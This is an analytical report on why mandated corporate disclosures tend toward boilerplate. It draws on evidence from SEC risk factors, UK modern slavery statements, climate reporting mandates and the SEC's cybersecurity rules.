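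Companies might write less generic text if investors complained about it, but evidence from Cohen and colleagues suggests that few investors read the filings. An investor who finds a risk section useless can sell the shares or ignore the section, and either way the company doesn't learn which paragraph to fix. Plaintiffs' lawyers and SEC staff respond to the text directly, which may be why companies write for them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. A good test would compare similar companies before and after they gained a reader with the power to demand changes.

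### The 2026 reform debate

Complaints about length are older than the 10-K requirement. In 1964, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, the SEC advised companies selling speculative securities to describe the main risks in "short, concise paragraphs". SEC Chair Paul Atkins, who voted for the 2005 rule as a commissioner, recalled in a speech on February 17, 2026 that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on what worries managers most. Instead, he said in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*, risk factors had become "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He did not blame the rule's wording.

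The SEC had tried a remedy in 2020 by requiring a summary from any company whose risk section exceeded 15 pages. Some companies may have cut their sections to stay under the limit, but Atkins said many more kept the long version and put a summary on top. The average risk section among S&P 500 companies grew from just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024, according to a report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California that Bloomberg Government cites in *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). This is what one would expect if companies write at length for legal protection, since adding a summary takes little work but deleting a warning might expose them to lawsuits.

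Atkins suggested two other remedies, depending on what risk factors are for. If they are mainly for investors, the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that affect nearly every business, such as natural disasters and new laws. He compared this list to the "general terms and conditions" of investing. Companies would refer to it and use the 10-K for their own risks. If risk factors are mainly a legal defense, the SEC could create a new safe harbor so that companies would not be liable for omitting the effects of widely publicized events likely to affect most companies. The 1995 law lets the SEC add exemptions by rule if they are consistent with the public interest and the protection of investors.

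Companies generally favored more protection from liability. Bloomberg Government reported that the US Chamber of Commerce backed a safe harbor for events that affect most companies. The law firm Jones Day wanted courts to treat a company's choice of which risks to disclose as an opinion. Investors who sued would then have to show that managers did not believe that opinion or had left out facts. Eric Juergens, a partner at Debevoise & Plimpton, compared risk factors to "a free insurance policy".

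Investors were more skeptical. The New York City Comptroller's Office argued that liability makes disclosure reliable. CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund, agreed that boilerplate driven by fear of lawsuits is unhelpful, but opposed a general list that would replace company-specific disclosure. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, made what seems the strongest objection, that when a risk is common to many industries, investors most need to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do.

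Covid-19 affected nearly everyone, but oil companies' shares fell far more than food companies'. A safe harbor for such widespread events would make it safer for a company to delete "a pandemic could harm our business", but it would also remove a legal reason to explain that the company has six weeks of cash if its shops close. Risk sections would probably become shorter, which some readers would welcome, but not necessarily more specific.

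The separate list may not replace companies' own warnings. If Atkins is right that lawyers write risk factors for lawyers, they may refer to the list and still keep those warnings, just as they kept the long text when the SEC asked for a summary. The list would work better with the safe harbor, because companies could then drop the duplicates without worrying about liability. Jasmine Wang, who teaches commerce at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg Government that changes to disclosure and to litigation have to go together.

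No proposed rule containing either remedy had turned up by early December 2026. In May, the SEC proposed exempting many companies from the requirement to disclose risk factors. Only "large accelerated filers" would still have to include them in annual and quarterly reports, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*. The minimum market value of publicly held shares for that group would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, and 80.8% of public companies would fall outside it, according to SRFC's *SEC Proposes Significant Overhaul of Public Company Filer Status Framework* (2026). Some of those companies are already small enough to omit risk factors. A November proposal covered executive and director pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

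The May proposal would return most public companies to something like the voluntary system that Nelson and Pritchard studied. Going by their results, companies that fear lawsuits would keep writing risk factors, and those that don't would write very little. That would remove a lot of boilerplate, along with any information the requirement had made the second group disclose.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

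Liability is the best-supported cause of long, general text, and copying has reasonable support. The case for the other causes rests more on argument. The causes probably reinforce one another, since a lawyer who fears a lawsuit will also want to reuse a paragraph that a court has already approved. But a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, protection from lawsuits won't persuade a company to reveal its supplier to competitors, and a page limit won't help if nobody cares about reading the disclosure.

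| Cause | Behavior it predicts | Remedy it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Companies write long lists of broad warnings and rarely delete any | Protect companies that make specific statements in good faith, and stop accepting generic warnings as a defense |
| Copying among peers | Wording spreads within an industry and among clients of the same adviser | Require facts that differ from company to company, and have reviewers question text that matches a competitor's |
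| Proprietary cost | Companies are vague about suppliers, products and weaknesses but open about harmless details | Allow delayed publication, or confidential reporting to a regulator |
| Low cost of repetition | Old paragraphs survive after the facts change | Require companies to mark changes from last year and confirm that the remaining text is current |
| No reader who acts | Quality stays low wherever vague text has no consequences | Give a named reader the duty to review the document and the power to demand changes |

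## What did the UK Modern Slavery Act produce?

American companies write long, vague risk factors partly because they fear lawsuits. Many of the statements that companies publish under the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 are just as generic, even though these companies have had very little to fear. The government can ask a court to make a company comply, but it has never done so, according to CMS's *Significant reforms to modern slavery reporting requirements*.

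Modern slavery is a loose term for work that people cannot refuse or leave, such as forced labor and debt bondage. Section 54 of the Act covers any company or partnership that supplies goods or services, does business in the UK and has annual revenue of £36 million or more. Each year it must publish a statement of the steps it took to ensure that there was no slavery or human trafficking in its business or supply chains. According to *Transparency in supply chains*, a guide from the Home Office, the ministry responsible, the board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it.

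The Act also suggests six topics:

- the company's structure and supply chains
- its policies on slavery
- its checks on its own operations and suppliers (due diligence)
- where the risks are and how it manages them
- how effective its measures have been
- staff training

But the Act provides only that a statement "may" cover these topics. Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* points out that a company can lawfully publish a statement that covers none of them. A company can also comply by declaring that it took no steps that year.

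### The race to the top

Parliament relied on investors, consumers, campaigners and other outsiders to read the statements and hold businesses to account, as the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Linking to the Modern Slavery Statement Registry* (2022) describes. Supporters expected competition to raise standards. If one supermarket traced where its tomatoes came from and said so, its rivals would look bad until they did the same. Parliament modelled the Act on California's 2010 Transparency in Supply Chains Act. Researchers who examined retailers' disclosures under the Californian law found them more symbolic than substantive.

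A race to the top depends on readers who can find the statements, compare them and take their money elsewhere. The Act originally provided no official place to find them. A nonprofit, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, set up a public registry in 2016. The government opened its own in 2021, but companies don't have to use it. The Commissioner's study estimated that the Act covered 16,000 to 17,000 companies, but the government did not publish a list of them, so a reader could not easily tell which statements were missing.

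Investors didn't seem to think the Act would cost or earn most companies much. *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act* (Carle and Brewer, 2023) reports that Cousins and colleagues (2020) found no significant unusual movement in share prices around public events leading up to the law's adoption. This finding doesn't show how investors treated the statements companies published under the Act.

### Companies that published nothing

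The simplest failure was publishing no statement. For *Modern Slavery Act* (2021), the Resource Centre checked more than 16,000 statements over five years and estimated that two in five of the companies covered did not comply. That figure appears to count only companies that published nothing, because the Resource Centre also estimated that three in five were reporting. Many of those that reported missed at least one of the three formal requirements, though the share that met all three rose from 19% in 2018 to 30% in 2020.

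Listed companies did better, probably because more people watch them. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK company reporting, published a review of 100 of them by researchers at Lancaster University, who found that one in ten had no statement (Lancaster University, *New research finds boardrooms must still do more to eradicate modern slavery*, 2022).

A company without a website may send its statement to people who ask for it instead of publishing it online. The Commissioner's team checked a sample of companies that had told the government registry they had no website, and found that 24 of them (73%) had one. Twelve of those 24 had no visible statement, according to *Dame Sara Thornton publishes IASC study on links to the UK Government's* registry. Some may have filled in the form carelessly, but nobody had caught the mistake.

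Compliance was much higher with another UK disclosure rule, which since 2017 has required employers with more than 250 staff to report the gap between men's and women's pay. About 87% of companies met the first deadline. *Agriculture and Modern Slavery Act Reporting* (Weir, Trautrims and Smyth, 2024) contrasts this with the agricultural companies covered by section 54, of which 51% had a statement more than a year after the Act took effect. The pay rules came with a list of the companies covered, a single public repository and an agency that planned to contact latecomers within a week. But they also asked for a few statistics that a payroll department can calculate, so the comparison can't show which feature raised compliance.

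### Statements that complied and said little

A company could meet every formal requirement and still tell readers almost nothing. The Resource Centre gives the example of Aramark, a large facilities management company, whose statement was fully compliant but did not describe any effort to identify slavery risks. It mostly discussed, in general terms, the company's use of a platform for auditing suppliers.

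The Lancaster researchers considered only a third of the listed companies' statements clear and easy to read. Most were fragmented and unfocused, and they often contained boilerplate. Just a quarter of companies gave results for any performance indicator, and 12% said they had used the indicators to make decisions. According to FM magazine's *UK's FRC highlights reporting obligations on modern slavery*, 72% had a link on the government registry, but most of the links led to an outdated statement from 2019 or 2020.

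In 2018 the Resource Centre scored the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock market, against 54 indicators. The average was 31 out of 100, though Marks & Spencer scored 78. Fewer than half gave any information about which countries, commodities or groups of workers in their supply chains were at risk. The average score for measuring effectiveness was 17%.

Even the government's own suppliers often failed to meet its guidance. In 2019 and 2020, two researchers graded the statements of 95 central government suppliers on each of the six topics, using three levels, the lowest of which meant basic conformity with the guidance. Most companies reached that level when describing their structure and policies, but more than 30% fell short on each of the other four topics. Only Vodafone reached the second level or better on at least four topics. The grades are somewhat subjective, and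 the two researchers' scores differed noticeably on due diligence and training, where many statements were close to the line between failing and basic. Some of the percentages could therefore shift, but hardly enough to show that the statements were good.

The same statements suggest that companies also write boilerplate because they haven't investigated, a cause that matters less for risk factors. Of the 95 companies, 93 did not report having mapped their supply chains or planning to. A company that has never traced its suppliers has few specific facts to publish, even if it wants to be open. The defense contractor Babcock reported that its exposure to modern slavery was low and that it had identified no cases. Hewlett Packard reported warning signs at eight suppliers, including workers being charged recruitment fees and, at one supplier, the withholding of passports. Someone reading quickly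 might conclude that Hewlett Packard had the bigger problem, when it may only have looked harder. If readers do conclude that, companies that investigate will damage their reputations by publishing what they find.

Lawyers may prefer cautious wording here too, but no company has been penalised under section 54. Companies' statements seem to be generic mainly because finding out the facts is expensive and nobody insists that companies report them.

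### Weak from the start

Statements under section 54 appear to have been weak from the start. In March 2016, a few months after reporting began, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2016) found that most of the statements published by then did not meet the Act's requirements and lacked adequate information.

Weir and colleagues provide the best test of what happened next. They and their predecessors at the University of Nottingham reviewed every UK-registered agricultural company above the turnover threshold in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021, with 50 companies in the last round. They used the same grading scheme each time, which gave up to five points for each of the six topics.

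| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies with a statement | 51% | 67% | 89% | 80% |
| Share of those statements meeting all three formal requirements | 38% | 30% | 46% | 45% |
| Companies meeting all three (the two rows above multiplied) | 19% | 20% | 41% | 36% |
| Average quality, out of 30 | | | 11.8 | 11.9 |

Weir and colleagues report that overall compliance was 19% in 2017, 41% in 2019 and 45% in 2021. The 2021 figure seems to be the share of published statements that met the formal requirements, rather than of companies. Calculated the same way as the earlier figures, compliance in 2021 was about 36%, so it had probably fallen since 2019.

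Many more companies complied than in 2017, but the quality of their statements barely changed between 2019 and 2021. Companies wrote somewhat more about their policies and slightly less about their risks. The score for measuring effectiveness stayed at 0.8 out of 5, and nearly half of the statements in 2021 scored zero on it. Larger companies did no better than smaller ones, so a lack of money doesn't seem to explain the poor results.

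Home Office guidance expects companies to improve their statements every year, but in 2021, 12% of the agricultural companies had changed nothing meaningful except the dates. This is a clear example of stickiness, though it preserved weak text rather than making good text worse. The researchers also found that few companies revisited their description of the business and its supply chains after first writing it.

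The evidence is limited because agriculture is one small sector and some companies entered or left the sample as their turnover crossed £36 million. If the newcomers wrote better statements than the companies they replaced, statements from the companies that stayed could have got worse without lowering the average. None of these studies measured specificity or shared wording year by year, as researchers have done for the 10-K. Still, there is no sign that the statements started at a high standard.

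Carle and Brewer are more optimistic. In 2021 the government asked 15,824 organizations to submit their statements. To find out whether this outreach led to more and better reporting, Carle and Brewer analyzed 30,849 entries in the government registry for statements from 2020 to 2022. On average, statements covered 5.50 of the six suggested topics for 2020, 5.53 for 2021 and 5.66 for 2022, which they interpret as progress following the outreach.

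This is weak evidence of better statements. The scores come from companies' own yes-or-no answers on the registry form, so a company that wrote one empty sentence about training could tick "yes". Averages were already above 5.5 out of 6, which left little room to improve. The statement's year explained only about 0.5% of the variation in scores. Most of the rise came in 2022, and the researchers know of no outreach on a similar scale that year.

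Outreach may have done more to increase the number of entries, which rose from 8,260 for 2020 to 14,989 for 2021 and then fell to 7,600 for 2022. But the registry had only opened in March 2021, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. The 2022 count may be incomplete because the researchers collected their data in January 2023, before all the statements for that year were due. Also, 83% of entries came from corporate groups whose subsidiaries were each counted separately, so the number of entries is not the number of statements.

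Companies on the registry said they covered nearly all of the topics, but agricultural companies earned about 40% of the available points in the Nottingham grades, which were based on reading the statements themselves. The two samples differ, but counting topics evidently misses most of what is wrong with these statements.

### Did good statements change anything?

Section 54 requires companies to describe their steps against slavery but not to take any, so even a detailed statement can leave a company's conduct unchanged. The Resource Centre concluded that the contents of statements had little bearing on whether companies reduced the risk. It noted that about 75% of FTSE 100 companies reported having a way for workers to complain, but that none reported receiving a complaint related to modern slavery. It seems more likely that workers at risk didn't know about the complaint lines or didn't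 trust them than that there was no abuse to complain about.

Whether disclosure changed companies' conduct is the least certain part of the record. The Resource Centre campaigns for stronger laws, and it acknowledges that statements may not reflect everything a company does. None of the studies of statements compared them with working conditions at the same companies or their suppliers. To measure the effect, researchers would need something like inspection results for similar companies above and below the £36 million threshold.

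The Resource Centre compares section 54 with American import bans on goods suspected of being made with forced labor. It reports that suppliers quickly repaid workers millions of dollars in recruitment fees after such bans. A supplier that loses access to the American market has an immediate reason to change, but suppliers lose nothing when a British company posts a weak statement on its website.

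### The 2026 reforms

By 2019, an independent review had recommended, as Weir and colleagues summarize it, that the government keep a list of the companies covered, make the six topics compulsory, provide a template, stop allowing companies to report that they had taken no steps, and introduce fines. The government promised changes after a consultation that year, and in January 2021 it again promised fines for companies that failed to publish statements. It then left the Act's reporting requirement unchanged for five more years.

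Two parliamentary committees called for a stronger section 54 in October 2024 and July 2025, along with compulsory due diligence and bans on imports made with forced labor. The government broadly agreed, but its commitments remained mostly statements of intention, according to Linklaters' *UK Government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties*. The Home Office updated its guidance in 2025, according to BIICL's *Strengthening transparency in supply chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*. Companies could still ignore that guidance and comply with the law.

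The government introduced amendments on June 30, 2026, in a bill mainly about immigration and asylum. The bill would make the six topics compulsory and require signatories to declare their statements accurate, according to Clifford Chance's *Proposed reforms to strengthen corporate reporting under the UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026) and Travers Smith. Companies that failed to comply could be fined up to £1 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is greater (Osborne Clarke, *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses*, 2026). The bill would also let ministers make the registry compulsory. It went from the House of Commons to the House of Lords on November 18, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), so it is not yet law. In *What reforms to the Modern Slavery Act mean for organisations*, Reed Smith expects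 enforcement to begin with the 2027 reporting year.

Fines and a compulsory registry should reduce the number of missing statements if someone checks. Making the topics compulsory will probably do less to reduce empty statements, because most companies on the registry already say they cover the topics, and "we train relevant staff" would count as covering training. The declaration of accuracy could discourage false claims, but it might also lead cautious directors to remove precise claims that might prove wrong.

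The bill leaves out any duty to investigate supply chains. On November 4, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, promised separate legislation on this. In *Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), he told Parliament that a government review had found the existing framework "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". The new legislation would require UK businesses with global turnover above £350 million, and foreign businesses with UK turnover above that amount, to identify, assess and address risks of labor exploitation and human rights abuses. Ingham (2026) reports in *Firms face product bans if forced labour checks are not carried out* that a company's products could be taken off sale if investigators found forced labor and the company had not made the necessary checks. The government has given no timetable.

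The parliamentary committee began pressing for this duty after a hearing with the fashion retailer Shein, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026). Shein's representative repeatedly declined to say whether its products contained Chinese cotton. Even the amended section 54 might not produce an answer, since a company could describe its supply chain without saying where its cotton was grown. A duty to investigate would at least make it harder for a company not to know where its cotton comes from.

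## Did climate-risk reporting improve when it became mandatory?

UK law left the content of modern slavery statements almost entirely optional, so their weakness can't show whether a stricter rule would have worked better. Climate reporting allows that comparison because, since 2010, companies have described their climate risks under loose official guidance, voluntary frameworks and detailed mandates, and researchers have measured the resulting text.

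### Guidance without new requirements

The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Disclosure Related to Climate Change* (2010) explained how existing requirements, such as those on risk factors and legal proceedings, applied to climate change, but added no new rule. A power company might have to discuss a planned limit on emissions, and a hotel chain might have to discuss its exposure to storms, but only if the matter was material. Each company chose its own words and figures.

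Companies seem to have treated climate much like any other risk factor. A review of S&P 500 filings, which the SEC later cited, found that in the years after the guidance, companies did not quantify their climate risks or the losses they had already suffered. McDermott Will & Schulte's *SEC Adopts Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rules* (2024) quotes the finding that companies tended to use "boilerplate language of minimal utility to investors".

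Many companies later published more, though often outside their SEC filings. When the SEC (2024) adopted new climate rules, it reported that nearly 40% of annual reports discussed climate. About 20% of public companies disclosed some information about their greenhouse gas emissions, as did almost 60% of those in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US companies. But the information was inconsistent and hard to compare, because a company could follow one reporting framework one year and part of a different framework the next.

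The 2024 rules would have required larger companies to report their emissions if material, and most companies to report severe-weather costs above set thresholds. The rules have never taken effect, so the evidence on detailed mandates comes from other countries.

### Voluntary frameworks and cheap talk

The best-known voluntary framework came from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set up at the request of the G20's finance ministers. Its 2017 recommendations fall under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. A company could declare its support for the TCFD and still choose which recommendations to follow. A climate scenario analysis, which works out how a business would fare under different amounts of warming or different climate policies,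 takes far more work than naming the committee that oversees climate risk. Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues (2025), in *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose*, cite the TCFD's own finding that only 11% of the companies it examined reported such an analysis in 2022.

To study thousands of these reports, researchers built ClimateBERT, a language model that classifies statements about climate. They started with a general model trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text, then trained it further on climate news, research and company reports. Finally, they trained it on passages that people had labeled, so that it could apply the same labels to new text. The labels show whether a passage is about climate, whether it contains a commitment or an action, and whether that commitment is specific.

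The Cheap Talk Index uses the last two judgments:

Cheap Talk Index = non-specific climate commitments / all climate commitments

Suppose a report contains two commitments, "we will cut our factories' emissions by 40% by 2030" and "we are determined to play our part in the transition". Only the second is vague, so the index is 0.5. Because the model learns from labeled examples, it may also classify "we will stop lending to new coal mines" as specific. The specificity measure used on risk factors counts names and numbers, and that sentence has neither. But the index covers only commitments, so a detailed description of flood risk doesn't affect it, and a company that makes no commitments can't be scored.

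*Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) used ClimateBERT to analyze disclosures by companies that supported the TCFD. It found that their support was mostly "cheap talk" and that they mainly disclosed the categories with the least material information. According to Gehricke and colleagues' summary, much of what companies disclosed after 2017 may have been old information in a new order, so some of the apparent progress may have been illusory.

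A larger study by the same team, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk* (2024), covered 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. The Cheap Talk Index rose by nearly 80% over that period. An increase of that size would take a company from three vague commitments in every ten to more than five. The index seems to capture something real, since companies with higher scores also had faster growth in emissions and more negative press coverage.

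Companies made more specific climate commitments when investors engaged with them directly about climate, but companies that joined a voluntary framework did not. This fits the explanation that text stays vague when no reader can demand changes. An investor who meets the managers can ask which factories a promise covers and check back a year later. However, the result is only a correlation, and investors may prefer to approach companies that are already willing to talk.

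### New Zealand's mandate

New Zealand was the first country to make companies report on climate under a comprehensive standard modeled on the TCFD. A law passed in October 2021 covers about 200 large listed companies, banks, insurers and fund managers. Their first compulsory reports were for financial years starting in 2023.

Gehricke and colleagues turned the country's standards into 58 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company explains which governance body is responsible for climate risks. For each question, software found the relevant passages in a report, and a language model answered from those passages and cited the pages. The researchers checked ten reports by hand and found that the model was right more than 91% of the time. A report's score is the percentage of questions answered "yes".

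| Section of the standards | Average score, voluntary reports (2015–2022) | Average score, mandatory reports (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 27 | 96 |
| Risk management | 18 | 74 |
| Strategy | 32 | 72 |
| Metrics and targets | 21 | 46 |
| All questions | 25 | 64 |

Reporting began to improve before the mandate took effect. The average had already reached 38 in the 2022 financial year, and part of that rise was probably due to the coming law. In a survey by the same researchers, 15 of 31 early reporters said they had started partly to avoid the rush and expense of adopting late. Comparing 2022 with 2023 may therefore understate the mandate's effect.

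Some companies would have kept improving without the mandate. After the researchers accounted for each company's own trend, scores in the first compulsory year were still roughly a third higher than the trend implied. The effect was statistically significant for listed companies but not for banks, insurers or fund managers. In a simpler model of the yearly averages, the mandate accounts for only about 3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-point rise in those averages. The mandate fairly clearly raised scores, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

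Metrics and targets, the section the researchers consider most useful to investors, improved least. One reason for the smaller improvement is that the standards let companies omit some of the hardest items in their first year. About 81% of companies used the exemption for expected future financial impacts, 77% for current financial impacts, and 64% for Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and customers. Companies also struggled to produce the figures. In the survey, 81% of respondents complained about a lack of reliable and comparable data and 75% about the cost, while only 27% worried about revealing commercially sensitive information. Concern about revealing sensitive information therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle here than a lack of data.

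Generic text can raise these scores, just as it can raise the topic counts from the UK's modern slavery registry. "The board oversees climate-related risks" would earn a point for governance, so companies could average 96 there with nothing but boilerplate. The rise from 21 to 46 for metrics and targets is better evidence that readers learned something, because it's harder to report an emissions figure in generic terms.

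### The EU's directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) first applied to reports for the 2024 financial year. *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity* (Bax, Paterlini and Valentini, 2026) compares those reports with earlier ones going back to 2020 for the companies in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of the euro area's largest listed companies.

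The study found that companies wrote more about climate risks relative to climate opportunities. It measured this as the logarithm of the ratio of sentences about opportunities to sentences about risks, adding one to each count so that the formula still works when a count is zero. The median fell from 0.417 to 0.001. If the logarithm is natural, companies went from about three sentences on opportunities for every two on risks to about equal numbers of each. This is a large change, and probably a welcome one for investors who had been reading mostly about opportunities.

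But the median Cheap Talk Index rose from 0.550 to 0.592. In a report with 100 climate commitments, about 59 would be vague instead of 55. The change is statistically significant and moderate in size. A randomly chosen 2024 report would have a higher index than a randomly chosen earlier one about two-thirds of the time.

Bax and colleagues interpret this as companies adapting their language to comply while keeping room to maneuver. They also mention more innocent explanations, such as legal caution and the use of templates while the rules were changing. Robinson and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the legal caution explanation. Their study suggests that companies make their environmental disclosures less verifiable and less forward-looking after competitors are sued over theirs.

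As with specificity in the 10-K, the number of specific commitments may have risen even as the ratio worsened, because the companies' climate sections grew throughout the period.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they measured different things. The New Zealand score records whether an item is present, while the Cheap Talk Index records how much of one kind of statement is vague. A company that had never mentioned a climate target could publish "we aim to reduce our emissions over time" and improve on the first measure while doing worse on the second. Leippold helped develop ClimateBERT and worked on the New Zealand study, but that study didn't calculate the Cheap Talk Index, and Bax and colleagues didn't count required items.

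The companies also differed in how much they had reported before the detailed mandates. Many of New Zealand's had published little or nothing on climate, so even a basic report was a big improvement. The EURO STOXX 50 companies, which are among the largest in Europe, were already producing long sustainability reports and had been subject to a looser EU law, the Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014. New Zealand's move from voluntary reporting to a detailed mandate may well have produced more new information than Europe's move from a loose mandate to a detailed one.

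The effect of differences between the rules is harder to assess. New Zealand's standards deal only with climate, whereas the CSRD covers a much wider range of environmental and social topics, so a European company had to divide its effort among more of them. That might encourage formulaic text, but neither study tested this.

The European result is also weaker evidence about what a mandate causes. Bax and colleagues had only one year of reports under the new directive and no comparison group, as they acknowledge. They pooled the four earlier years, so a steady rise in cheap talk that began before the directive would look like an effect of it. The rise of nearly 80% between 2010 and 2020 makes this a serious possibility. EU directives also bind companies only once their member state has put them into national law, and some states may not have done so in time for the 2024 reports.

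The mandates seem to have made companies cover more subjects, including risks they had preferred not to dwell on, but there is little evidence that they made companies' promises more precise. A fair test would measure both the range of subjects and the precision of promises in the same reports, and compare companies just above and just below the size at which a mandate applies.

### Whether investors use the figures

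Several of the new standards require companies to estimate how much climate change will cost or earn them, an estimate that four out of five New Zealand companies postponed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Climate-Related Financial Impact Disclosures Relevant to Equity Markets?* describes a study of estimates that companies around the world had published voluntarily. The estimates were large, averaging about 5% of a company's assets for the cost of climate risks and about 10.5% for the benefit of climate opportunities.

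If investors believed these figures, companies with bigger expected losses should be worth less, other things being equal. The researchers found no such relationship overall. The estimates were also unrelated to bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which traders can buy and sell a share. These spreads tend to narrow when investors are better informed.

Requiring numerical estimates evidently did not prevent empty disclosures. Some companies gave the same dollar figure for several different risks, and others entered placeholders such as "1" or "100". The researchers used an algorithm and GPT models to check the explanations and judged 42% of the figures to be badly supported or otherwise of low quality.

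Poor quality doesn't fully explain investors' lack of interest, because the estimates were still unrelated to share values after the researchers removed the worst ones. But companies were worth less if they reported costs from physical risks, such as floods, that they considered imminent, or costs from the transition to a low-carbon economy that they considered likely. Investors apparently read at least some of the estimates but gave no weight to distant or speculative ones.

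Investors may have been too dismissive of the opportunities companies reported. Companies that predicted larger gains later earned more revenue from green products, at least outside North America, so the predictions were informative. Share prices did not reflect that information, except among some groups of European companies.

Companies volunteered all of these estimates, so a mandate with auditing might produce better ones, but the researchers doubt that compulsory estimates would be the most effective way to redirect investment. The New Zealand evidence on that point is mixed. For funds whose managers were covered by the law, the carbon intensity of holdings rose relative to other funds after the law was passed, then fell relative to them after reporting began.

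### Governments retreat

By the time this evidence appeared, several governments were already cutting back their reporting requirements. The SEC adopted climate-disclosure rules in 2024, suspended them within a month while opponents challenged them in court, and stopped defending them in March 2025. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), published on June 3, proposes to withdraw them. The SEC argues that it never had the authority to adopt the rules and estimates that withdrawing them would save companies about $4.9 billion a year. It took comments until August 3, according to Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026), and appears not to have made a final decision by early December.

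On policy grounds, the SEC argues that existing rules already bring out material climate information tailored to each company. It expects that under the 2024 rules, companies unsure of what is material would give investors too much trivial detail. It also doubts that standardized figures would be comparable, since companies would choose different methods and assumptions.

The study of financial impacts supports the last point for long-range forecasts, but the objection is weaker for the cost of a hurricane that has already happened. Fear of liability does make companies write too much, as their risk factors show. But the existing rules are the same ones under which companies, after 2010, produced the boilerplate that the SEC itself later cited as a problem. *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that the managers opposed the withdrawal,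 telling the SEC that mandatory disclosure provides valuable information that isn't always available elsewhere.

In February 2026 the EU exempted around 80% of the companies previously covered by the CSRD and postponed the directive's timetable. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which took over the TCFD's work after it disbanded in 2023, has also simplified some of its emissions requirements. But the ISSB's standards are still spreading. According to the estimate in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, companies that make up at least 40% of the world's stock market value should eventually have to report under them.

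California has two climate disclosure laws. SB 261 requires US companies with revenue above $500 million that do business in the state to describe their climate-related financial risks every two years. SB 253 requires those with revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions every year. On November 18, 2025, a federal appeals court blocked enforcement of SB 261 during an appeal but let SB 253 stand (Hurst, de Bernier and colleagues, 2025, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*). The order protects members of the business groups that sued, including the US Chamber of Commerce (Farella Braun + Martel, *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal*). The first emissions reports under SB 253 were due on August 10, 2026. The order against SB 261 still appears to be in force, so for now California can require those groups' members to publish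 their emissions but not to describe their climate risks.

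## What have the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules produced?

Companies publish climate reports and modern slavery statements every year, whether or not anything has happened. The SEC's July 2023 cybersecurity rules require a similar annual description, plus a report only after a serious attack. The rules therefore let readers compare what companies write about an event with what they write about a routine process.

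As with climate, the SEC had tried guidance first, in 2011 and 2018. Its staff still found that companies gave very different amounts of detail about attacks and sometimes mixed cyber risks with unrelated ones, according to the SEC (2023). The new rules have two parts:

- **Item 1.05 of Form 8-K**, the form on which US public companies report significant events, covers any cybersecurity incident that a company decides is material. Within four business days of that decision, the company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact.
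- **Item 106 of Regulation S-K** covers the 10-K. Each year a company must describe how it manages material cyber risks, how its board oversees them, and which managers are responsible. It must also disclose whether such risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the attack, but it may not delay that decision unreasonably. If it doesn't yet know some of the required facts, it must add them later in an amendment. The US Attorney General can postpone a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

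*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) reprints excerpts from AT&T's filings that show the difference between specific and boilerplate disclosure. In an 8-K, AT&T reported that attackers had entered its workspace on another company's cloud platform and, between April 14 and April 25, 2024, copied records of customers' calls and texts. In its 10-K, it wrote that its audit committee reviews cyber risks and that its security chief leads "a large team of highly trained security professionals", which most large companies could also say.

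### The first incident reports

The law firm Debevoise reviewed the reports of the 11 companies that used Item 1.05 in its first 100 days, beginning on December 18, 2023. The companies reported quickly, on average 5.45 business days after detecting an attack. Eight filed within four business days, although the rule allowed them longer.

But the companies often didn't yet know what the attack would cost. The SEC had expected most companies to work out the financial effect while deciding whether an incident was material. Only one company reported a material disruption of its operations in its first filing, and another reported a material effect on its results three weeks later. The other nine identified no material impact. Most companies wrote that they had not determined that the incident was reasonably likely to affect their financial condition or results, which closely follows the wording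 of the rule.

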